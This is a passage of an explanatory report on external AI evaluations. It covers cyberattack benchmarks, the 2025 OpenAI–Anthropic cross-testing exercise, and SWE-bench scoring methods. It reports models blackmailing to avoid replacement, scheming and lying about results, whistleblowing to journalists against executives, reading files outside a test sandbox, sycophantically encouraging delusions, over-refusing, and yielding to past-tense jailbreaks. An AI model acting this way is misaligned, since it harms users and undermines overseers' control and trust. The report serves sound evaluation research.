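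| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | TakeOverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | Anthropic, 35 tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | Anthropic, 35 tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | Anthropic, 35 tasks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | Anthropic, 35 tasks |

Small differences between rows mean little, because the testers used different harnesses. Princeton HAL gave OpenAI's o1-preview 20%, twice what Zhang and colleagues had found. Anthropic left out five of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure problems, so a model that scored 100% on its version could score as low as 87.5% on the full test. Anthropic also found grading errors that had marked correct answers as wrong, and warned that its figures might not match its earlier ones. These problems don't cast doubt on the overall rise from 7 solved tasks to nearly all of them in about 20 months.

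### Why a perfect score is uninformative

In 2024, a lab could use Cybench to argue that a model was unlikely to threaten a well-run company network if it failed every task that took human teams more than 11 minutes. That argument doesn't work for a model that solves every task, but a perfect score doesn't show that the model could attack such a network either, because the tasks are small and self-contained. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities".

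Saturation also hides differences between models. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on Cybench, but Opus 4.6 scored 15.2% and Mythos Preview 84.0% on Anthropic's in-house test of exploiting known flaws in the Firefox browser.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including newer, less saturated ones, and found that the released version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that this comparison was misleading because many of those benchmarks were close to saturation and some of the scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5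 in ability.

A test can saturate well below 100%. ExploitGym, one of the newer public benchmarks, asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60–70% of these flaws can be exploited in the test's default setting. A score of 65% could therefore be close to the maximum, although a reader would probably assume the model had failed a third of the test.

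Private tests can saturate too. Irregular, an AI security company that tests models for several labs, has a private suite of short tasks called Atomic Challenges. The company's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models scored near zero on the hardest tier until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra averaged a 100% success rate in two of the suite's three areas.

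### Six runs out of ten against three

UK AISI tests models on longer operations using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several computers. One range, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model starts with access to the network and must plan and carry out the rest of the attack. The networks are small and have no active defences, so success is only weak evidence that a model could attack a company with a competent security team.

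AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten runs per model are too few to show that Mythos Preview was better, let alone twice as good.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, quantifies this. If the two models were equally likely to succeed, every way of dividing the 20 runs into two groups of ten would be equally likely. There are 184,756 such divisions, and 68,332 of them split the 9 successes at least as unevenly as 6 to 3, in either direction. The p-value is therefore about 0.37, which means that equally good models would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

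GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, so Mythos Preview would have needed to succeed in 9 of 10 for the difference to meet the usual standard of p below 0.05. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, testers would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would be expensive, since a single run can use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI also plots the average number of steps completed, which provides more information from the same ten runs because it counts partial progress.

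Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, while every other model had failed all ten. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The difference between 3 successes and none isn't statistically significant by itself either (p is about 0.21). Mythos Preview was probably the stronger model, but the best evidence for that comes from benchmarks with hundreds of tasks.

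### Forecasts that fell behind

AISI also measures progress with a set of shorter tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take a human expert. It uses a model's results to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, which is about 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which is about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

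The forecasts were far too low, as a rough calculation shows. Mythos Preview was released just over six months after Sonnet 4.5. In that time, a time horizon of 16 minutes would have grown to about 28 minutes on the slower trend and 41 minutes on the faster one. Yet Mythos Preview solved all six tasks estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth as well after AISI removed the token limit.

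These results also show that AISI's suite was becoming too easy for such models. Its longest task is 12 hours, so AISI can't use it to measure the task length at which their success rate would start to fall. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly because models succeed so often without the limit that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but the results understate what models can do with more computing power.

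Other uncertainties affect the estimates less. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Leaving out any one model would still have given a February figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar rate. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

The shared suite let outsiders see that progress had outpaced the forecasts. AISI has also compared open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, whose weights labs keep private. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. For labs that rely on restricting access, the gap suggests how long the restriction will keep an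 ability from becoming widely available.

### FrontierCyber and real targets

In a capture-the-flag task, somebody has planted a weakness for the model to find. Irregular plants none in its newer private suite, described in *FrontierCyber*. The suite uses real phones, databases, networks and online services with their normal defences. Irregular gives the model an objective but doesn't tell it where to look.

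Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on the same version of the suite. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges in advance by predicted difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
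| All 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |

With this many challenges, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference of 23 percentage points. The margin of error is about 8 points if the challenges are independent, but it could be wider because challenges on similar targets may succeed or fail together.

The difficulty ratings seem less reliable than the totals. Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. A lab couldn't use the ratings alone to forecast which challenges the next model would solve.

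The failures on Elite challenges are weak evidence of a limit on a model's ability. A model able to solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. Also, if nobody has planted a weakness in a challenge, nobody can be sure that it has a solution, and a model may fail because there was nothing to find. Cybench avoided this problem with its solution scripts.

Real targets also make the suite harder to use for forecasting. Irregular reports the flaws models find so that the targets' makers can fix them. Once they do, later models face a somewhat different test. Irregular avoided this problem with Astra and Sol by comparing them on the same version, but this works only for models it can test together or retest.

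### What outside tests added for the labs

OpenAI decided that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattack. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of complete attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

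The four public benchmarks in OpenAI's assessment had mixed value, and OpenAI's own work made two of them more useful. On ExploitBench, which covers known flaws in a browser component, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspected contamination, because on one task the model failed with the flaw it had been given and then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI built its own version from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still clearly outperformed Sol on it. OpenAI also found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro misjudged some answers, and reported an improvement to the maintainer.

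The strongest evidence for the Critical level came from tests by OpenAI's own experts. They had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, both widely used and well defended, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours. It took 29 hours to defeat a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to defeat the official release.

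Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular alone, it might have placed Astra below Critical. The test conditions may explain the difference, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested without public internet access. If OpenAI's results are right, Irregular's external test understated a risk that OpenAI's in-house test revealed.

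Irregular nevertheless gave OpenAI information that two in-house demonstrations could not. It showed that the improvement extended across a wide range of real products, and estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with Sol. A lower cost lets attackers with less money afford repeated attempts.

Outside testing also provided evidence of a limit on Mythos Preview's abilities. Nearly all of Anthropic's own capture-the-flag tests were saturated, so it gave an early version of the model to outside partners. The model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert more than 10 hours, but failed on a range that simulated industrial equipment. Anthropic cited this failure as evidence that the improvement was limited. The range was probably Cooling Tower, which a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed in AISI's tests by May. A reassuring result on one version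 of a model may therefore not hold for the next, even when both have the same name.

By September, Anthropic had dropped Cybench from its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The cyber chapter had four capability tests. Two were Anthropic's own, and the other two, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, were public tests that OpenAI also used for Astra that week. Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations itself but said that outside evaluators' findings contribute to its risk judgements and launch decisions. One partner found that Mythos 5.1 had used a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated this as a low-severity incident.

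### Similar scores, different risk levels

Models from four labs can be compared on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of long attack scenarios. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the labs' figures were comparable. It later reported 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for Astra.

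Sol and Mythos Preview thus performed almost equally well, but their developers treated them differently. OpenAI placed Sol below its Critical level. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its cyber capabilities, although Anthropic's scaling policy did not require this, according to *Overview*, another page of the web summary of the model's card. As with VCT, each lab had other evidence. Even with identical evidence, they could have reached different conclusions because they were asking different questions.

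A risk level depends partly on who the lab thinks might misuse the model. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared how twelve developers' safety policies described potential attackers as of April 2026. For cyberattack, he found descriptions that differed widely in both skill and detail:

- Amazon's policy described a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field.
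- Magic, a small AI developer, specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power.
- Google DeepMind's referred to well-resourced state actors.
- OpenAI's mentioned professional hackers and people acting alone.
- Anthropic's described no cyber attacker at all.

A model that can complete AISI's network attack is alarming to a lab worried about undergraduates, because the model could supply most of the skill they lack. A lab worried about states learns much less from this result, since a capable state can already break into a small, undefended network. That lab would care more about FrontierCyber's hardest challenges.

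The score that matters also depends on the assumed attacker. If a model succeeds in 30% of runs and each run is independent, an attacker who can try ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. With a model that succeeds in 60% of runs, the chance is above 99.9%, so the two models are almost equally useful to that attacker. But for an attacker whose first failure would alert the victim, the second model doubles the chance of success. James Zhang similarly asks whether 5 or 100 attempts better represents the time and money an attacker has.

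OpenAI's threat model for Astra was broader than the labels James Zhang found in its 2025 policy. It covered well-resourced groups, smaller operations, and harmful actions the model might take without a user asking. The last case has no human attacker, so measuring how much a model adds to someone's skills doesn't help. Evaluators need to know what the model can do alone and whether it stays within its instructions, and a capability score measures only the first.

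## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Whereas cyberattack tests measure what a model can do, alignment tests measure what it tends to do, particularly whether it follows its developer's intentions when a user or situation pushes it not to. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house alignment and safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called this the first major exercise of its kind between labs. Because each lab's in-house tests served as external evaluations of the other's models, the exercise is a fairly direct check on whether outside tests find what a lab's own tests miss.

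### Models, access and safeguards

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both labs also ran the tests on their own models for comparison. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The two Claude models can answer with or without these steps.

Both labs used the public API, the interface software developers use to send requests to a model. The results therefore may not hold for ChatGPT or the Claude app, which can add instructions and safety filters to the model. Each lab also relaxed some of its models' filters so that the other could complete its tests. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) add in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that the labs exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings.

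OpenAI and Anthropic did not always test Claude Opus 4 with the same settings. OpenAI usually ran it with reasoning switched on, while Anthropic switched reasoning off for its largest test. This matters because OpenAI found that Opus 4 did worse on some tests when reasoning was switched on.

### Instructions and jailbreaks

OpenAI's first group of tests covered the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority among the instructions a model receives. The system prompt, which a developer writes and the user normally doesn't see, should outrank the user's messages. In one test, the system prompt contained a password and the user tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000, so the test could not rank them. On a harder version with a secret phrase, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini.

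In another test, the user tried over several messages to talk the model out of following its system prompt. Both Claude models did better than o3, but OpenAI had expected this because its testers had found the messages by attacking OpenAI's own models, and then replayed them word for word to Claude. Suppose 10% of all possible attacks work on each of two models, and a tester keeps only the attacks that work on the first. All of these will work on the first model, but if the second model's weaknesses are unrelated, only about 10% will work on the second, even though it is no safer.

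A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model provide content it should refuse. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in roughly 20 ways, for instance by translating it or adding distracting instructions. A grading program rated the harm in each response, and the main score covered the most harmful tenth of attempts. o3 and o4-mini resisted the jailbreaks slightly better than the Claude models, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly the least resistant.

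OpenAI's researchers then read many of the failures and concluded that Claude's lower scores were mostly due to grading errors. In one case, a landlord asked for polite ways to turn away families, old people and disabled people. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which explained how to screen tenants lawfully. These errors affected every model, but Claude models more often, because the grader was poor at judging answers that redirected a request without flatly refusing it.

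One disguise, putting the request in the past tense, revealed a weakness in the Claude models. They refused to describe effective tactics for promoting racism, but answered when asked which tactics had been effective in the past. o3 was more resistant to this disguise.

OpenAI also told models to act as a maths tutor who guides students without giving the answer, and then tried to talk them into giving it. Sonnet 4 without reasoning and o3 did best, but they failed on different prompts. Sonnet 4 tended to accept claims that the tutoring rules had changed. o3 resisted those claims but was more likely to give in to appeals to authority or kindness, such as a request to help a blind learner. A lab that tested only with attacks that had worked on its own model would probably underestimate the other model's weaknesses.

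### What a refusal costs

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI ran two tests of factual recall, one about real people and the other, SimpleQA, made up of short questions with a single correct answer. The models could not look anything up, though all of them do very well on such questions when they have web access.

The Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, so they made few false statements but also gave few correct answers. OpenAI's models nearly always attempted the SimpleQA questions, and got more right and many more wrong. Which lab's models did better depends on how many correct answers it takes to outweigh a false one.

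OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 declined 62% of the music questions in SimpleQA and was right on 50% of those it answered. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 81% and was right on 25% of those it answered. Out of 100 questions, Opus 4 would therefore give about 19 right and 19 wrong answers, and Sonnet 4 about 5 right and 14 wrong.

| Scoring rule, per 100 questions | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
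| Number of wrong answers | 19 | 14 | Sonnet 4 |
| Number of right answers | 19 | 5 | Opus 4 |
| Share of attempted answers that are right | 50% | 25% | Opus 4 |
| 1 point per right answer, minus 1 per wrong answer | 0 | −10 | Opus 4 |
| 1 point per right answer, minus 3 per wrong answer | −38 | −38 | Tie |
| 1 point per right answer, minus 5 per wrong answer | −76 | −67 | Sonnet 4 |

Sonnet 4 was less reliable when it answered, but it scores better if the test counts only false statements. A model that declined every question would also score well, because it would make no false statements. Choosing the penalty in the last three rows means judging how sure a model should be before it answers. If a model loses k points for a wrong answer and has a probability p of being right, it gains on average only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty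 of 3 and 83% for a penalty of 5. A medical service might reasonably want the highest threshold, while someone playing a pub quiz would want no penalty.

OpenAI said that a model should decline rather than give a wrong answer when it is unsure, but it also complained that refusals limited Claude's usefulness. It took the refusals as a sign that the Claude models are aware of their own uncertainty. Its results only weakly support this, because o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same overall ratio of right to wrong answers. If Claude had declined mainly the questions it would have got wrong, its remaining answers should have been more accurate than o3's, unless it would have been less accurate than o3 had both answered every question.

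Another debatable rule in the test about people was that a single wrong detail made the whole response a hallucination. This favours short answers. If a model gets each detail right 95% of the time, independently, a one-detail answer fails 5% of the time and a ten-detail biography fails about 40% of the time.

At Anthropic, Bowman and colleagues also measured refusals, looking at how often models refused requests that carried little risk of harm. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rate, with high scores in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4. OpenAI had measured refusals due to lack of knowledge, whereas Anthropic measured refusals because of possible harm. Someone who read only one of the reports could easily be misled about which lab's models refuse too much.

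### Scheming

OpenAI designed its scheming tests with Apollo Research. The tests put a model under pressure and check whether it misbehaves and then lies about it. In one of the 13 scenarios, a model could get a restricted tool only by promising not to use it, but using it would produce a much better result. In another, the model had an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished it.

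OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model and averaged the rates of scheming. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest averages, and Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini did poorly. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that every model averaged below 25%. These averages don't show how scheming is spread across scenarios. A model that schemes every time in two of the 13 scenarios and never in the rest averages 15%, as does one that schemes 15% of the time in all of them. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model's rate was zero, below 5% and below 50%.

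The two labs' models did almost equally well overall, even though OpenAI had developed nearly all the scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models. If that gave Claude an advantage, Claude might do slightly worse on neutral scenarios, but 13 scenarios are too few to tell.

### Misuse and sycophancy in simulated conversations

In Anthropic's largest test, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 played the user in long conversations and invented the setting, starting from 250 instructions that Anthropic had written. Claude also graded the results, and the grading was blind to the model's identity in nearly all cases. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Bowman and colleagues say that clear differences between models are generally meaningful, but warn that the absolute scores are not, because they depend on a fairly arbitrary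 choice of starting instructions.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated readily with misuse. When a system prompt encouraged permissiveness, they helped simulated users plan attacks on sporting events and dams, and provided recipes for drugs and bombs. Users usually only had to ask directly. o4-mini also cooperated more than the Claude models did. Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but resisted more, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

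A second automated tester from the same lab ran 50 investigations per model and tended to use many short conversations. In its tests, OpenAI's models were again somewhat easier to misuse, but o3, which had looked safest in the first test, no longer did better than the Claude models.

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or praising them too much. Every model showed some sycophancy, though Anthropic was less worried about o3. In the most troubling conversations, a simulated user described apparently delusional beliefs. The models usually disagreed and suggested help at first, then became encouraging after a few turns. This was most common in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 congratulated a user who had stopped taking psychiatric medication and believed that a friend could switch off streetlights by walking under them.

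Anthropic also used scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. o3 blackmailed someone in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. These figures can't be compared with those of the other models, because Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two reasoning models. Anthropic recommends treating the results as proof that models sometimes behave this way, not as a ranking.

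### New findings and confirmations

By OpenAI's account, most of Anthropic's findings did not surprise it. OpenAI said that its internal tests had already shown its reasoning models to be more robust, that the results on misuse were broadly in line with its existing work, and that it was already making a major effort to reduce sycophancy. Outsiders can't check these statements, and a company has some reason to say that it already knew about its faults.

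OpenAI called some of the scenarios new, including those about whistleblowing. In one, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and found that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times as much water per person as the slums. When executives moved to reverse its changes, it emailed journalists. Anthropic considers such behaviour concerning because a model could misjudge the evidence or act on a misleading prompt. OpenAI, by contrast, said that the same results in these unusual scenarios gave it more confidence in how well its models generalise.

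Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's tests, but did not say which ones. It would be useful to know whether these included the high refusal rate and the vulnerability to the past-tense jailbreak.

Comparing the two reports on o4-mini provides the best evidence that outside tests can find what in-house tests miss. OpenAI's jailbreak test placed the model among the robust ones, but Anthropic found it too willing to help with misuse in its test conversations. The results probably differ because OpenAI disguised individual requests, whereas Anthropic used permissive system prompts and long conversations. According to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic later argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use. The comparison doesn't prove that OpenAI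 was unaware of the problem, because OpenAI may have caught it with other tests.

All of these models were already public, so the exercise could not have affected the decisions to release them. Both labs reported progress in newer models, OpenAI with GPT-5 and Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.1. But GPT-5 came out weeks before the reports, and neither lab attributed a particular change to the exercise.

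Both labs learned about their own tests. OpenAI's grader made more mistakes on Claude's answers than on those of OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI would have had trouble noticing without running Claude. Anthropic said that testing OpenAI's models had shown it many ways to improve its evaluations. Stein-Perlman's argument leaves out this benefit to the lab that wrote the test.

### Unfamiliar models

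Neither lab claimed that its comparison was precise. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a simple text-only harness built for Claude, without OpenAI's own mechanism for using tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in tool use in about 6% of all conversations. Typically, the model wrote that it was using a tool and then ended its turn without doing so.

Such errors can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic had this problem with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their setup, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. A lab that uses another organisation's test on its own model avoids this problem because it knows how to run the model properly.

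Competition between the labs could also have distorted the results. The reports show little sign of this, since Anthropic rated o3 at least as well aligned as its own models and OpenAI reported that Claude led on following instructions. Still, each lab knew that the other was about to publish a similar report on it, which may have made both more polite.

### What happened afterwards

More than a year later, the two labs were discussing another round. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that an agreement was close. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes it as legally binding. Each lab would get API access to the other's commercial models and would not keep the data from its tests. Neither company had presented the deal as complete. The deal covers only commercial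 models, so the results would again come too late to inform the decision to first release a model. Deleting the data could also make it harder to recheck the grading, and such rechecking proved important in 2025.

A lab can test a rival's public models without any agreement. Anthropic had already run blackmail and similar scenarios on 16 models from developers including Google, Meta and xAI. In 2026 it continued testing several developers' models in simulated deployments. One-sided testing is easier to arrange, but the other developer doesn't relax its filters or check the results.

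Anthropic expected joint exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise with unfamiliar models. It thought releasing test materials would reach more people, and had been preparing several. Later in 2025 it published Petri, an open-source framework for alignment tests.

AISI adopted Petri and built a tool on top of it that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. With this tool, models were much less likely than with the original to consider whether they were being tested. AISI's version is therefore probably better for assessing risk, but its scores can't be compared directly with Anthropic's.

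### Shared blind spots

A second lab's tests add little if they fail for the same reasons as the first lab's, and OpenAI and Anthropic test models in similar ways. Both put them in artificial scenarios and use other models to grade much of the output. They also share advisers. Apollo Research helped design OpenAI's scheming tests, and Anthropic thanks Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn in its report for helping to arrange the exercise.

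A model's awareness of being tested could mislead both labs. OpenAI found that o3 and Opus 4 had both reasoned that a scenario was probably a test, and said that this made the results harder to interpret. Anthropic's conclusion that no model was "egregiously misaligned" has the same weakness, and a similar finding from OpenAI would not have removed it. An analysis published by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, expresses uncertainty about whether current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned leading model about a year later.

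This objection is strong for tests of scheming, where a model has a reason to hide its behaviour, but much weaker for the other tests. For example, a model that gives detailed advice to a simulated terrorist has failed whether or not it suspected it was being tested. The two labs' tests overlapped less in subject than in method. Only Anthropic reported a test of sycophancy, and only OpenAI reported one of factual recall.

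AISI's tool shows that an outside organisation can reduce a shared weakness even when it starts from a lab's own software. AISI also checked whether models could tell its simulated conversations from records of its staff's real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Comparing tests with real use could expose a fault in both labs' scenarios that comparing the labs' scores could not.

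## SWE-bench Verified: the same benchmark run in different ways

A lab that runs a public benchmark on its own model knows the model well, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic in their joint exercise. But it also chooses the tasks, tools and settings, and readers compare its score with scores from labs that made different choices. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, is a well-documented example because labs routinely reported scores on it when they released new models.

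### How the benchmark works

Each task comes from a GitHub issue (a bug report or request for a change) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must edit the code to resolve the issue. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second set already passes on the old code, and checks whether the edits have broken anything else. The model solves the task only if the edited code passes every test.

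The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many unfair tasks. In one, the tests required a warning with exact wording that was not in the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task. OpenAI discarded a task if even one reviewer found a serious fault, which eliminated 68.3% of those reviewed. Together with the creators of SWE-bench, it released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. Reviewers estimated that 196 of these would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

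OpenAI also used the benchmark to assess risk, as one of several tests for whether a model had reached the Medium level for acting autonomously under OpenAI's safety policy.

### How the labs ran it

The labs' own documents describe the following methods.

| Model | Tasks | Method |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 477 | Average of 4 trials |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 477 | Added prompt that stressed checking solutions |
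| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 489 | Command-line, file-editing and planning tools |
| Claude 4 models | 500 | No planning tool, reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently the Claude 4 setup, average of 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on, average of 25 trials |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort, average of 5 trials |
| Google's Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command-line, file and submission tools, average of 10 trials |

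OpenAI left out 23 tasks because their reference solutions did not reliably pass on its computers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists all 23, so another lab could calculate its own model's score on the remaining 477 tasks. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark independently, leaves out 16 tasks for similar reasons (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). Scores reported as SWE-bench Verified have been based on 477, 484, 489 or 500 tasks.

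Anthropic changed its method so often that only the Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scores in the table in its Opus 4.6 system card are comparable with each other. It also reported two scores for Sonnet 3.7 on the same 489 tasks. The online notes *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* give these as 63.7% with an ordinary setup and 70.3% when Anthropic used more computing power to generate solutions in parallel and rank them.

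Some of these changes improve a test, and others probably have ordinary causes, such as a technical failure that spoils several trials just before a launch. But most people who see a score never read how it was produced.

### What the missing tasks could change

Suppose a model solves 382 of OpenAI's 477 tasks, a score of 80.1%. Its score on the full benchmark could be anywhere from 76.4% (382 out of 500), if it failed all 23 missing tasks, to 81.0% (405 out of 500), if it solved them all, a range of 4.6 percentage points. OpenAI did part of this calculation in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, noting that GPT-4.1's score of 54.6% would fall to 52.1% if the missing tasks counted as failures.

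Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 on all 500 tasks, and OpenAI later reported 74.9% for GPT-5 on 477 of them. GPT-5 could have scored anywhere from about 71.5% to 76.1% on the full set, so the 23 missing tasks alone could have put it behind Claude Sonnet 4.

They probably didn't, because a model is unlikely to fail all of them or solve all of them. If the model with 382 solutions solved 12 of the missing 23, its full score would be 78.8%, a drop of 1.3 points. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks and found that this would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on the benchmark's official leaderboard by only 0.1 points, from 59.9% to 59.8%.

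### How much is chance

Chance also affects which tasks a benchmark contains. If the 500 tasks are a random sample from a larger pool of similar tasks, the standard error of an 80% score (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 3.5 points either way.

Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, because an unusually easy set helps both. If one model solves 30 tasks that the other fails, and fails 20 that the other solves, it leads by 10 tasks, or 2 points. The standard error of that lead is about 1.4 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

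Averaging several trials reduces a different source of error, the variation between runs. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving 100 of the tasks and always gets the same result on the other 400. Its score would typically vary by about 1 point between single runs, while the average of 5 trials would vary by about 0.4 points and the average of 25 by 0.2. Anthropic's changes to the number of trials therefore matter little, but switching reasoning on matters more because it can change the average itself.

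Many advertised improvements are no larger than these uncertainties. GPT-5 led Sonnet 4 by 2.2 points. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, an unofficial compilation of Anthropic's scores, puts the later gains at 0.52 to 3.7 points per step. The smallest is equivalent to fewer than three tasks. The compilation's total rise, from 22.0% for Claude 3 Opus to 81.42% for Opus 4.6, is far too large to come from chance or missing tasks, though better harnesses may have contributed.

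### The effect of the harness

GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier version of the original benchmark, was 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with the best one OpenAI listed in 2024. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. It then retested key models, which scored significantly higher than before. Its graph now shows only results from the new setup by default.

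Even the software that reads a model's answers can affect its score. On GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI found that GPT-4o's score rose from about 46% to 54% when a model, rather than a simple pattern-matching program, extracted the final answers. The same change moved GPT-4.1's score by less than 1 point. Using one method for every model therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors cancel out when models are compared.

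ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, provides a much larger example. It puts a model in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The model's score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model on two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every lab's models the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long.

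| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (rounded cost) | Provider Adapter harness (rounded cost) |
|---|---|---|
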